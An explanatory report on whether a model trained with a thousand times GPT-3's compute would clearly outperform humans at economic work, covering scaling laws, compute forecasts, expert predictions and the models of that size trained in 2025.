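# Would a Model a Thousand Times Larger Than GPT-3 Clearly Outperform Humans at Economic Work, and How Would Investment Respond?

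## The question asked in 2020 and what it means

Large language models are computer programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and code. In the late 2010s researchers found that the same basic design kept improving when they made it larger and gave it more text and computing power, which they call scaling. In May 2020 the company OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest such model. Two months later the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, asked whether a successor a thousand times larger would be "obviously superior to humans over a wide range of economic activities". He expected markets, and perhaps states, to invest heavily if it were, and progress to slow otherwise. Models of that size have existed since 2025, so both halves of his prediction can now be compared with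 what happened.

GPT-3 is a network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this was ten times as many as any earlier dense model had. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (units of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word), mostly from web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. The training compute, or total arithmetic, was about 3.1 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating the corrections to the parameters triples the work to six operations, so the total is about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion.

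Jones put the computing cost at $5 million and guessed at another $10 million for labour. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, had estimated the computing cost at $4.6 million by pricing 355 years of work on a single graphics processor at the cheapest cloud rate.

GPT-3 attracted attention more for its generality than for the quality of its work. Earlier models needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas GPT-3 could do many tasks given an instruction and a few dozen examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. It answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test this way, matching systems built for that task. But it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its long passages lost coherence and contradicted themselves.

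### How developers train and run a model

Most of GPT-3's successors go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually follows becomes more probable. The measure of success is the loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token:

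L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely options. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of older text, where the previous best was 35.8.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. A widely used one is

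L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters constants that researchers fit to experiments. Enlarging N and D shrinks the last two terms at a predictable rate. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the loss kept close to the predicted curve.

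However, the formula doesn't predict how useful a model will be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's later models on an internal test set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the 2026 models with striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. When Jones asked the question in 2020, a company with enough money could buy a lower loss with some confidence, but it could only guess what work the resulting model could do.

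Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the predictor into a useful assistant. It includes further training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Brown and colleagues already expected pure prediction to run into limits and named reinforcement learning as one way past them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki concedes, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes, that such reasoning drastically raises capability but leaves perplexity unchanged. Pretraining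 has since picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion per token for GPT-3. Whoever runs the model pays for these operations every time, whereas training is a one-off expense. Brown and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages of output, a few cents of electricity.

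### Jones's argument

Jones uses "overhang" to mean a period when people can already build a far more capable system but have not realised it, so its arrival takes everyone by surprise. He feared that the world was in an overhang, and that GPT-3 would lead Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

Jones's case began with budgets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. He rounded the total to $100 billion. He argued that companies with such budgets could afford a $1 billion model immediately, and that existing tech investment could plausibly support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times. Waymo, the driverless-car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from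 market. Jones also considered technical constraints, including the supply of text and chips, but thought the main thing missing was executives who saw language models as a source of profit.

The $1 billion figure assumes that a petaFLOPS-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, costs about $1,000. Jones put the thousandfold model at one zettaFLOPS-day, or a million petaFLOPS-days. With the cheapest consumer chips, the price of a petaFLOPS-day could in theory drop to $25, which would reduce the model's cost to $25 million, though he strongly suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent anyone from reaching that efficiency.

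If such a model were obviously superior to humans over a wide range of economic activities, which Jones thought plausible, investment would arrive through ordinary market mechanisms until the largest models absorbed a substantial share of world GDP. In principle, this leaves room for spending per model to grow another thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Jones doubted that existing markets could fund this, because commoditization (rival products becoming so alike that competition drives price towards cost) would remove the incentive. Governments or companies worth $100 trillion might fund it instead. He estimated that the Apollo programme took a share of GDP equal to about $1 trillion today.

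Jones also sketched a more extreme path, in which the thousandfold model can design better algorithms and hardware. Progress would then depend on more than the amount invested, because the models would increase how much progress each dollar buys. In that case, he expected world output to double in four years, the pace that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano associates with a "slow takeoff". At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

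If the model disappointed, the world would be left with what Jones called "HyperGoogle", a very good information service, and the computing power behind the largest models would grow only as fast as hardware improved. Jones noted that this computing power was doubling every 3.5 months, mostly because of rising investment. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about three years, compared with twenty at the pace of Moore's law, which is one doubling every two years or so.

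The two branches do not cover every case. The first requires a model that is obviously superior, and the second requires one that is, in Jones's wording, not even obviously a challenger to human supremacy. Jones made no prediction for a model that is clearly a challenger but not clearly superior, such as one that beats professionals at some work, loses to them at other work and needs supervision throughout.

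### Three readings of "a thousand times larger"

| Reading | GPT-3 | A thousand times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Effective compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Any mix of arithmetic and better methods worth 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 2020 efficiency |

Jones used both of the first two meanings. He estimated that the larger model would need 10 trillion tokens by assuming that data grows with the square root of compute, so there he meant a thousand times the compute. But he estimated that its output would cost $2 a page by multiplying GPT-3's running cost by a thousand, which is right only if the parameters grow a thousandfold. One model can hardly fit both estimates. Under the square-root rule, a thousand times the compute means about 32 times the data and 32 times the parameters (about 5.5 trillion), and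 a page would cost about 6 cents. Training a model with 175 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 10^28 FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

His zettaFLOPS-day is also only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 275 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A thousand times GPT-3's compute would cost $3.6 billion at his price.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the arithmetic, a model trained that way with a hundred times GPT-3's compute counts as a thousand times larger. Of the three measures, this one probably tracks what a model can do most closely. It is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on estimates of how much compute each improvement saved, and savings in pretraining are a poor guide to the value of post-training.

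From here on, "the thousandfold model" means a successor with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including post-training. This report measures size by compute because Jones's billions of dollars buy compute, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of a training run. Parameter count is a poor guide because many models use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token, so they can have enormous parameter counts and modest costs. A model trained today with this much compute also benefits from years of better methods, which makes it a stronger candidate than an enlarged GPT-3 would have been in 2020. If it falls short of the threshold, size alone would have fallen short too, but if it passes, its success might be due to better methods rather than size.

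### What the threshold requires

"Superior to humans" is too vague to test. It contains at least five separate requirements, and a model can meet some but not others.

Quality is the most familiar measure of performance. To measure it, someone who knows the field should compare the model's work with a competent professional's work on the same task. Brown and colleagues asked several hundred people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones, and the participants had difficulty. That was a remarkable result in 2020, but writing 200 words that pass for a journalist's is a lower standard than doing a journalist's job, and the two are easy to confuse.

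Jones did not say how many activities make up a "wide range", and the answer depends on whether one counts occupations, tasks or wages. He also did not limit the phrase to work at a computer. But a model that only handles text cannot lay bricks or nurse a patient, so the phrase cannot sensibly mean the whole economy. A reasonable minimum would be outperforming humans in many dissimilar occupations, rather than in one or two, such as programming, where training data is plentiful and a machine can check the answers.

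A model whose typical output is good can still be unreliable if its worst outputs are bad. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time but still needs a person to filter out the remaining 1%, which limits how far its operator can expand. Legitimate work has the same problem, and errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Some well-known measurements require much less reliability than an employer would. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that models complete with 50% reliability. Its researcher Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that the resulting forecasts extrapolate from METR's own tasks and leave out real-world factors.

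A model must also be able to work unaided. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, and continued whatever text a user typed. An employee receives a vague assignment, finds the missing information, uses tools, and notices when the result is wrong. Developers use the word "agent" for a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The ability to work unaided matters commercially because a model that makes a professional faster sells at the price of software, while the maker of a model that replaces the professional can compete for the salary.

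The remaining requirement is cost, which Jones considered as a possible constraint on scaling and dismissed because even $2 a page is cheap next to a human writer. But the full cost also includes the large amount of text that reasoning models and agents generate and the customer never sees, plus the time of anyone who has to check the work. If checking takes a third as long as doing the job, the saving in labour can't exceed two thirds, however cheap the model becomes. An unreliable model is therefore expensive to use, and very good average quality does little to offset that.

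### Why the superiority has to be obvious

Jones's argument depends on investors being able to see what a model can do. Executives and fund managers put up $1 billion because they believe a model is superior, and the most persuasive evidence they can get is customers replacing staff or signing contracts. A narrow or disputed advantage that only specialists could detect, using carefully designed tests, would not trigger the investment he described.

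Jones thought GPT-3's economic value was already obvious. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern agreed with him on nearly everything technical, including that a model 100 to 1,000 times larger was worth building and cheap by the standards of governments and large companies. But Gwern observed that researchers had shown little interest in GPT-3's announcement, and doubted that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. In the discussion below Jones's post, a reader asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the underlying design, had not already trained such a model. Another participant answered that Google's laboratories did not believe in scaling. Nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill", having found the people with the budgets much harder to convince than he had assumed.

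Investors may also spend before a model reaches the threshold. One commenter in the same discussion conceded a 30% chance that extra scale would bring nothing of economic use, but argued that a company should still spend the billion dollars because the other 70% offered a chance to be first with a trillion-dollar technology. Heavy spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that any model has reached the threshold.

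## What forecasters expected from a thousandfold increase

To forecast what a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 could do at paid work, researchers in 2020 had to predict its loss from compute, its test scores from its loss, and its usefulness from its test scores. Scaling laws covered only the first step.

### How far the loss should fall

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power of training compute, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text:

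L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. A thousandfold increase multiplies the loss by 1,000^−0.050, or 0.71, a cut of 29%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

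They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. They estimated that a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model with about 155 times the parameters on only six or seven times the text. Over the next two years, several developers built models larger than GPT-3 and trained them on roughly the same number of tokens, 300 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that favouring model size over training text was a poor use of a training budget. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, varying the length of training for each size, and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the model, on the same schedule whatever the length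 of the run. This made short runs look worse than necessary and skewed their estimate towards larger models. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on nearly every test.

Their fitted version of the formula with separate terms for size and data is

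L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Three cases show what it implies for the thousandfold model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Thousandfold model, balanced | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.79 |
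| Thousandfold model, no extra text | 175 trillion | 300 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.95 |

The balanced model follows the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and training it takes 6 × 1.6 trillion × 32 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore means about nine times GPT-3's parameters and a hundred times its text. Text grows more because GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, so most of the new compute goes toward raising that ratio to 20. Jones's square-root rule, under which parameters and text grow by the same factor, holds only if the starting model is already balanced. The added text accounts for about 85% of the improvement. A developer who kept GPT-3's text and multiplied the parameters by a thousand would use the same compute and get about a quarter of the improvement.

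The first formula gives a 29% cut in loss and the second only 11%. Most of the difference comes from the second formula's constant, 1.69, which is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model. The loss above that floor drops from 0.31 to 0.10, or by more than two thirds, so the second forecast can sound like a marginal gain or like the removal of most avoidable error, depending on whether one quotes the total loss or the loss above the floor.

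These values are approximate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found that rounding in the published constants biases its predictions. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would require over 600,000 experiments, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The thousandfold model also has a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less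 to run.

### From loss to test scores

Even an exact forecast of the loss would reveal little about how well a model could do a job, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen compares a model that chooses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name with one that always chooses correctly. Their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Bringing a dead character back to life ten sentences later adds far less than that to a model's loss, though any reader would notice. The scaling laws predict the average loss but not which mistakes will disappear.

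Lukas Finnveden tried to fill this gap in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Brown and colleagues had published scores for eight models of different sizes in eleven categories of test, including translation, trivia, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that zero meant guessing and 100% meant the best score he thought possible, which he put about 5% above human performance where a human score existed. He then plotted the scores against loss instead of model size, because size would have misled him: all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, an inefficiently large amount for the small ones. He used one of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to estimate the compute needed to reach each level of loss.

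Most categories improved at similar, steady rates. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose steeply. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the data. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, where progress tends to slow, and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic, because the scores had not yet begun to level off.

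On these fits, reaching near-maximum scores, which are roughly human level, would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but thought a 10,000-fold increase might be. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times was more likely than not to be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Allowing for better software and possible shortages of data, he lowered the estimate to $10–100 billion, and he expected cheaper hardware to reduce it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. At his prices, $1 billion bought 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the thousandfold model is at the optimistic end of his range.

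He also asked whether there was enough text. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens, a small fraction of the 32 trillion the later formula requires. Google's scanned books might add four trillion words. Judging by Google's search index, the web held 10 to 100 times more text than Common Crawl, mostly of lower quality. Finnveden concluded that developers could find at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl held if there was enough economic interest.

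Finnveden expected a model with near-maximum scores to be more than good enough to automate customer service, routine assistant work and much of what a research assistant does, but he thought it would probably not automate most economic activity. His forecast falls between Jones's two branches.

In 2022 and 2023 he checked the trend against later models by adding Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to his graphs. He also switched to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts faster progress for the same compute. PaLM-2's average was close to the trend, as far as he could tell from a leaked figure for its size. GPT-4 had published scores on only four of his tests. It scored above the trend on school science questions, below it on tests of pronouns and reading comprehension, and level with it on the fourth. He judged its average to be on trend, or slightly disappointing given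 the better methods OpenAI presumably used. GPT-4 used an estimated 65 or so times as much compute as GPT-3, so he had checked the trend over less than a hundredfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the method on 36 models of 11 designs. The researchers hid the larger models' results, fitted an S-curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. When they extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error on two broad collections of tests was 6 percentage points. Individual tasks were harder to predict, and some deviated sharply from any smooth curve. The error also grew as the predictions extended further, and a thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases in a row. Extrapolating from the models of 2023, Epoch AI expected scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks,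 to pass human level at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 200 times GPT-3's compute. It gave a 90% chance that this would happen by 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. On this forecast, a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would probably outscore people on the test.

Forecasters had no comparable data for the remaining step, from doing well on tests to doing jobs. None of Finnveden's tests is hard for an able adult, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman ability. Test designers had also removed many questions that existing language models could answer, which made the tests harder for models but no more like work. Finnveden put some weight on breadth, reasoning that a single model that did well on nearly all the tests after seeing at most a hundred examples of each could probably learn many other tasks, including some that people pay for.

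### The case for scale

Gwern bases his argument for expecting more on what a model learns by predicting text. The strong scaling hypothesis, as he defines it, holds that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to predict all the data. On this view, researchers don't have to build in reasoning or planning separately.

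Gwern supports this by following a model through training. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning grammar and common word associations reduces it to around 2. The remaining errors are harder to eliminate. They concern cause and effect, who knows what, and where an argument is heading. Humans manage about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that a model that matched them would have to understand whatever people understand when they read, and could replace them in any job that consists of writing text. The last fractions of a bit are the most valuable because they come from getting rare and difficult cases right.

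The argument is strongest as a claim about the end point of training, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* itself lists reasons why training might never get there. The useful signal might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists, or a larger model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern had long found the argument unconvincing for such reasons, until GPT-3's results changed his mind.

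He projected that a model 100 to 1,000 times larger would have a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73, and believed this would still be short of human level. He compared this fall of nearly 30% with the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he put at about 50%, but he gave GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in natural-log units. In the same units as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the earlier fall was only 25%. This correction helps his case, because it means the next thousandfold increase should lower the loss by at least as large a percentage as the step that had so impressed him. However, he said he did not know what abilities this would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

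Two years later Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, found that the trends were still holding and made new predictions. He has since said his most important mistake was predicting that the largest companies would keep their models from the public for fear of embarrassment. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed them all into releasing products. He was right about scaling but did not foresee how companies would react to it, which is the other half of Jones's question.

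### Biological anchors

In the same month as Jones's post, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a much longer attempt to estimate how much compute "transformative AI" (TAI) would need. She set a far higher bar than Jones did, defining TAI as a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She based her estimates of the model's size and training length on quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the brain.

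For her main estimates she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses to do as much work as a person does in one second, called a subjective second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α taken from scaling experiments. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

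Cotra illustrates the effect of H with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a small model, between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with three billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. People need several hours to learn a new game well, and Cotra sets the horizon at one subjective hour. Each example therefore lasts 3,600 subjective seconds, and the model needs about 65 billion examples. Training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 70 times the compute used for GPT-3, for a model with less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters.

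She then weighed six anchors, assuming the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Multiple of the thousandfold model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to peak productivity | 10^28 | 30 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 30,000 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, tasks of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10 million | 10% |
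| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 100 million | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of around a year | 10^38 | 300 billion | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 300 trillion | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the last figure is too low. The median for every anchor is well beyond the thousandfold model.

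Cotra gave most weight to the longer horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still less useful than a human in almost every language-based job. Evolution seems to have selected animals for fast learning over generations of months or years, and she used the length of those generations as a rough guide to how much experience the same selection might need in a machine.

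She also described ways around the problem. People can immediately reward a model for steps that they know pay off later, as parents do with homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and later reasoning models rely on something close to this. Or they may find that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. She believed that short-horizon models could already automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour, including customer service, scheduling, routine programming and some repetitive factory work.

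Cotra ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27, because she thought some company would already have paid for such a model if it promised substantial profits. Jones, who argued that there might be an overhang, thought companies were failing to do this. Cotra's discount was small at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it hardly changes her view of the thousandfold model, but it shows that a forecast can depend on whether the forecaster trusts companies to notice an opportunity.

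Cotra's central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. She based that figure largely on one paper about image recognition. The measured rate for leading models was closer to 200%, meaning efficiency roughly tripled each year. When John Crox put measured values into a successor to her model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

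The correction also changes the comparison with the thousandfold model. Efficiency that triples every year improves about 240-fold in five years. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then be equivalent to one trained with about 7 × 10^28 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This is more than the lifetime anchor but still less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median. Even with its largest error corrected, Cotra's framework suggests that such a model would do a good deal of valuable work but would not transform the economy by itself.

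### What text prediction might leave out

Sceptics could accept all the scaling curves and still deny that scaling would produce a competent worker. They argue that such a worker needs abilities that next-token prediction rarely or never exercises. Much of this argument comes from people who took scaling seriously.

Memory is one of them, because a model like GPT-3 stops changing when training ends and loses whatever it picks up from a conversation once the text no longer fits in its input. An employee who forgot every client and every correction overnight would be of limited use, however much they knew. More training beforehand lowers the model's loss but does not help it retain what it learns afterwards.

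The averaging described above makes models less reliable. Cotra expected models to be best at whatever they practise most. Every sentence gives them practice in grammar, but few passages depend on a detail from a hundred pages earlier. Errors of consistency, which are the costly ones in a contract or a large program, should therefore persist long after the prose has become fluent.

Planning is the hardest ability to judge from a loss curve. Pretraining scores each token immediately, so the loss doesn't measure whether a plan would work out a month later. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden conceded that no score on his tests would give much direct evidence about long-term planning, deep understanding of particular people or the ability to produce new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a model that beat the tests would still be much worse than humans at many important tasks.

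Gwern would reply that the written record is full of plans and their results, so a good enough predictor has to model them. This is plausible, but we can't tell from it whether a thousandfold increase is good enough. A more practical answer is that developers don't have to sell a bare text predictor. They can attach a store of notes, let the model check its work with other software, and train it further on whether whole tasks succeed. Finnveden allowed for this when he added that some simple variation on a scaled-up model might be very capable. The sceptical case is therefore strongest against the literal version of Jones's question, in which GPT-3 grows and nothing else changes. It is a much weaker guide to the models that companies actually built.

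### Expert panels and scored forecasts

Forecasters without a model of their own have mostly expected too little. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. On average they expected 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had scored 67.6%, passing the June 2023 forecast fifteen months early. Chinchilla used only about twice GPT-3's compute. Much of the surprise therefore came from better use of compute, which a forecast based on spending alone would have missed.

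More recently, most forecasters again underestimated AI progress, this time on a larger scale. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have held up well if read as six to eighteen months. Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet progress still exceeded his March 2025 projection of what AI could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued.

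Yet experts still give distant dates for AI that outperforms professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every such occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming it happens this century.

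The two findings are compatible because Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of overall progress, whereas the panel's date depends on the slowest occupation. If AI passed the 90th percentile in 95 out of 100 occupations by 2030 but didn't pass it in the other five until 2050, the median expert would be exactly right, but would probably have underestimated most test results before then. So 2050 is a poor estimate of when AI will reach Jones's threshold, which requires a wide range of activities but allows exceptions.

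Todd's results are still a reason to treat the panel's dates as late, since they show that both experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred on questions whose answers are now known. They don't show how late the dates are, because a forecaster can be too slow about the next 18 months and about right on how long it takes to master the least documented parts of a profession. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes predicting that AI will improve very fast from predicting that it will transform the world. He considers the first prediction clearly correct, which is why he finds it puzzling that growth and job losses have been so hard to see.

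## What happened when models of that size were trained

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained the first publicly known model of the size Jones had asked about. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) records it as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with slightly more compute. It gained no clear lead over models trained with about a tenth as much.

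### How much compute the models used

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it. If the number of chips and the length of the run are public, Epoch multiplies them. Otherwise it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and can be off by a factor of five.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Certainty |
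|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 | Low precision, from chips and training time |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 160 | Rough, but very likely below GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 200 | Low precision, possibly several times too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 | Speculative, with a likely range of 160 to 650 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | High precision |
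| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | Rough |

GPT-4.5's compute is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from test scores, which is circular here because a model that scored badly for its size would look smaller than it was. GPT-4.5's cost suggests it was larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million and Grok 4's training at around $500 million. If OpenAI and xAI paid about the same for each operation, GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 650 times GPT-3's compute. So GPT-4.5, the model that most led people to think scaling had failed, was probably between a fifth and two thirds of the size Jones had in mind.

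At Jones's price of $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, training Grok 4 would have cost $5.8 billion. xAI paid less than a tenth of that, so the thousandfold model was well within the budgets he had listed.

The firmest figures for 2026 models come from Anthropic. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two Anthropic co-founders who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed some of the company's figures. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than 320 times GPT-3's compute. McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used far less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

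OpenAI has been less specific. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it credits its 2026 flagship to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would fit almost any amount of compute. The strongest models of 2026 are therefore missing from the table. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low case of 10 and a high case of 80. Anthropic reached the frontier mostly with models below that threshold.

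### How people received the largest models

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in autumn 2024 had said companies were no longer getting enough out of larger pretraining runs, and that GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

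Until then, each full generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. A GPT-5 on that trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, more than three times as much as the thousandfold model. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

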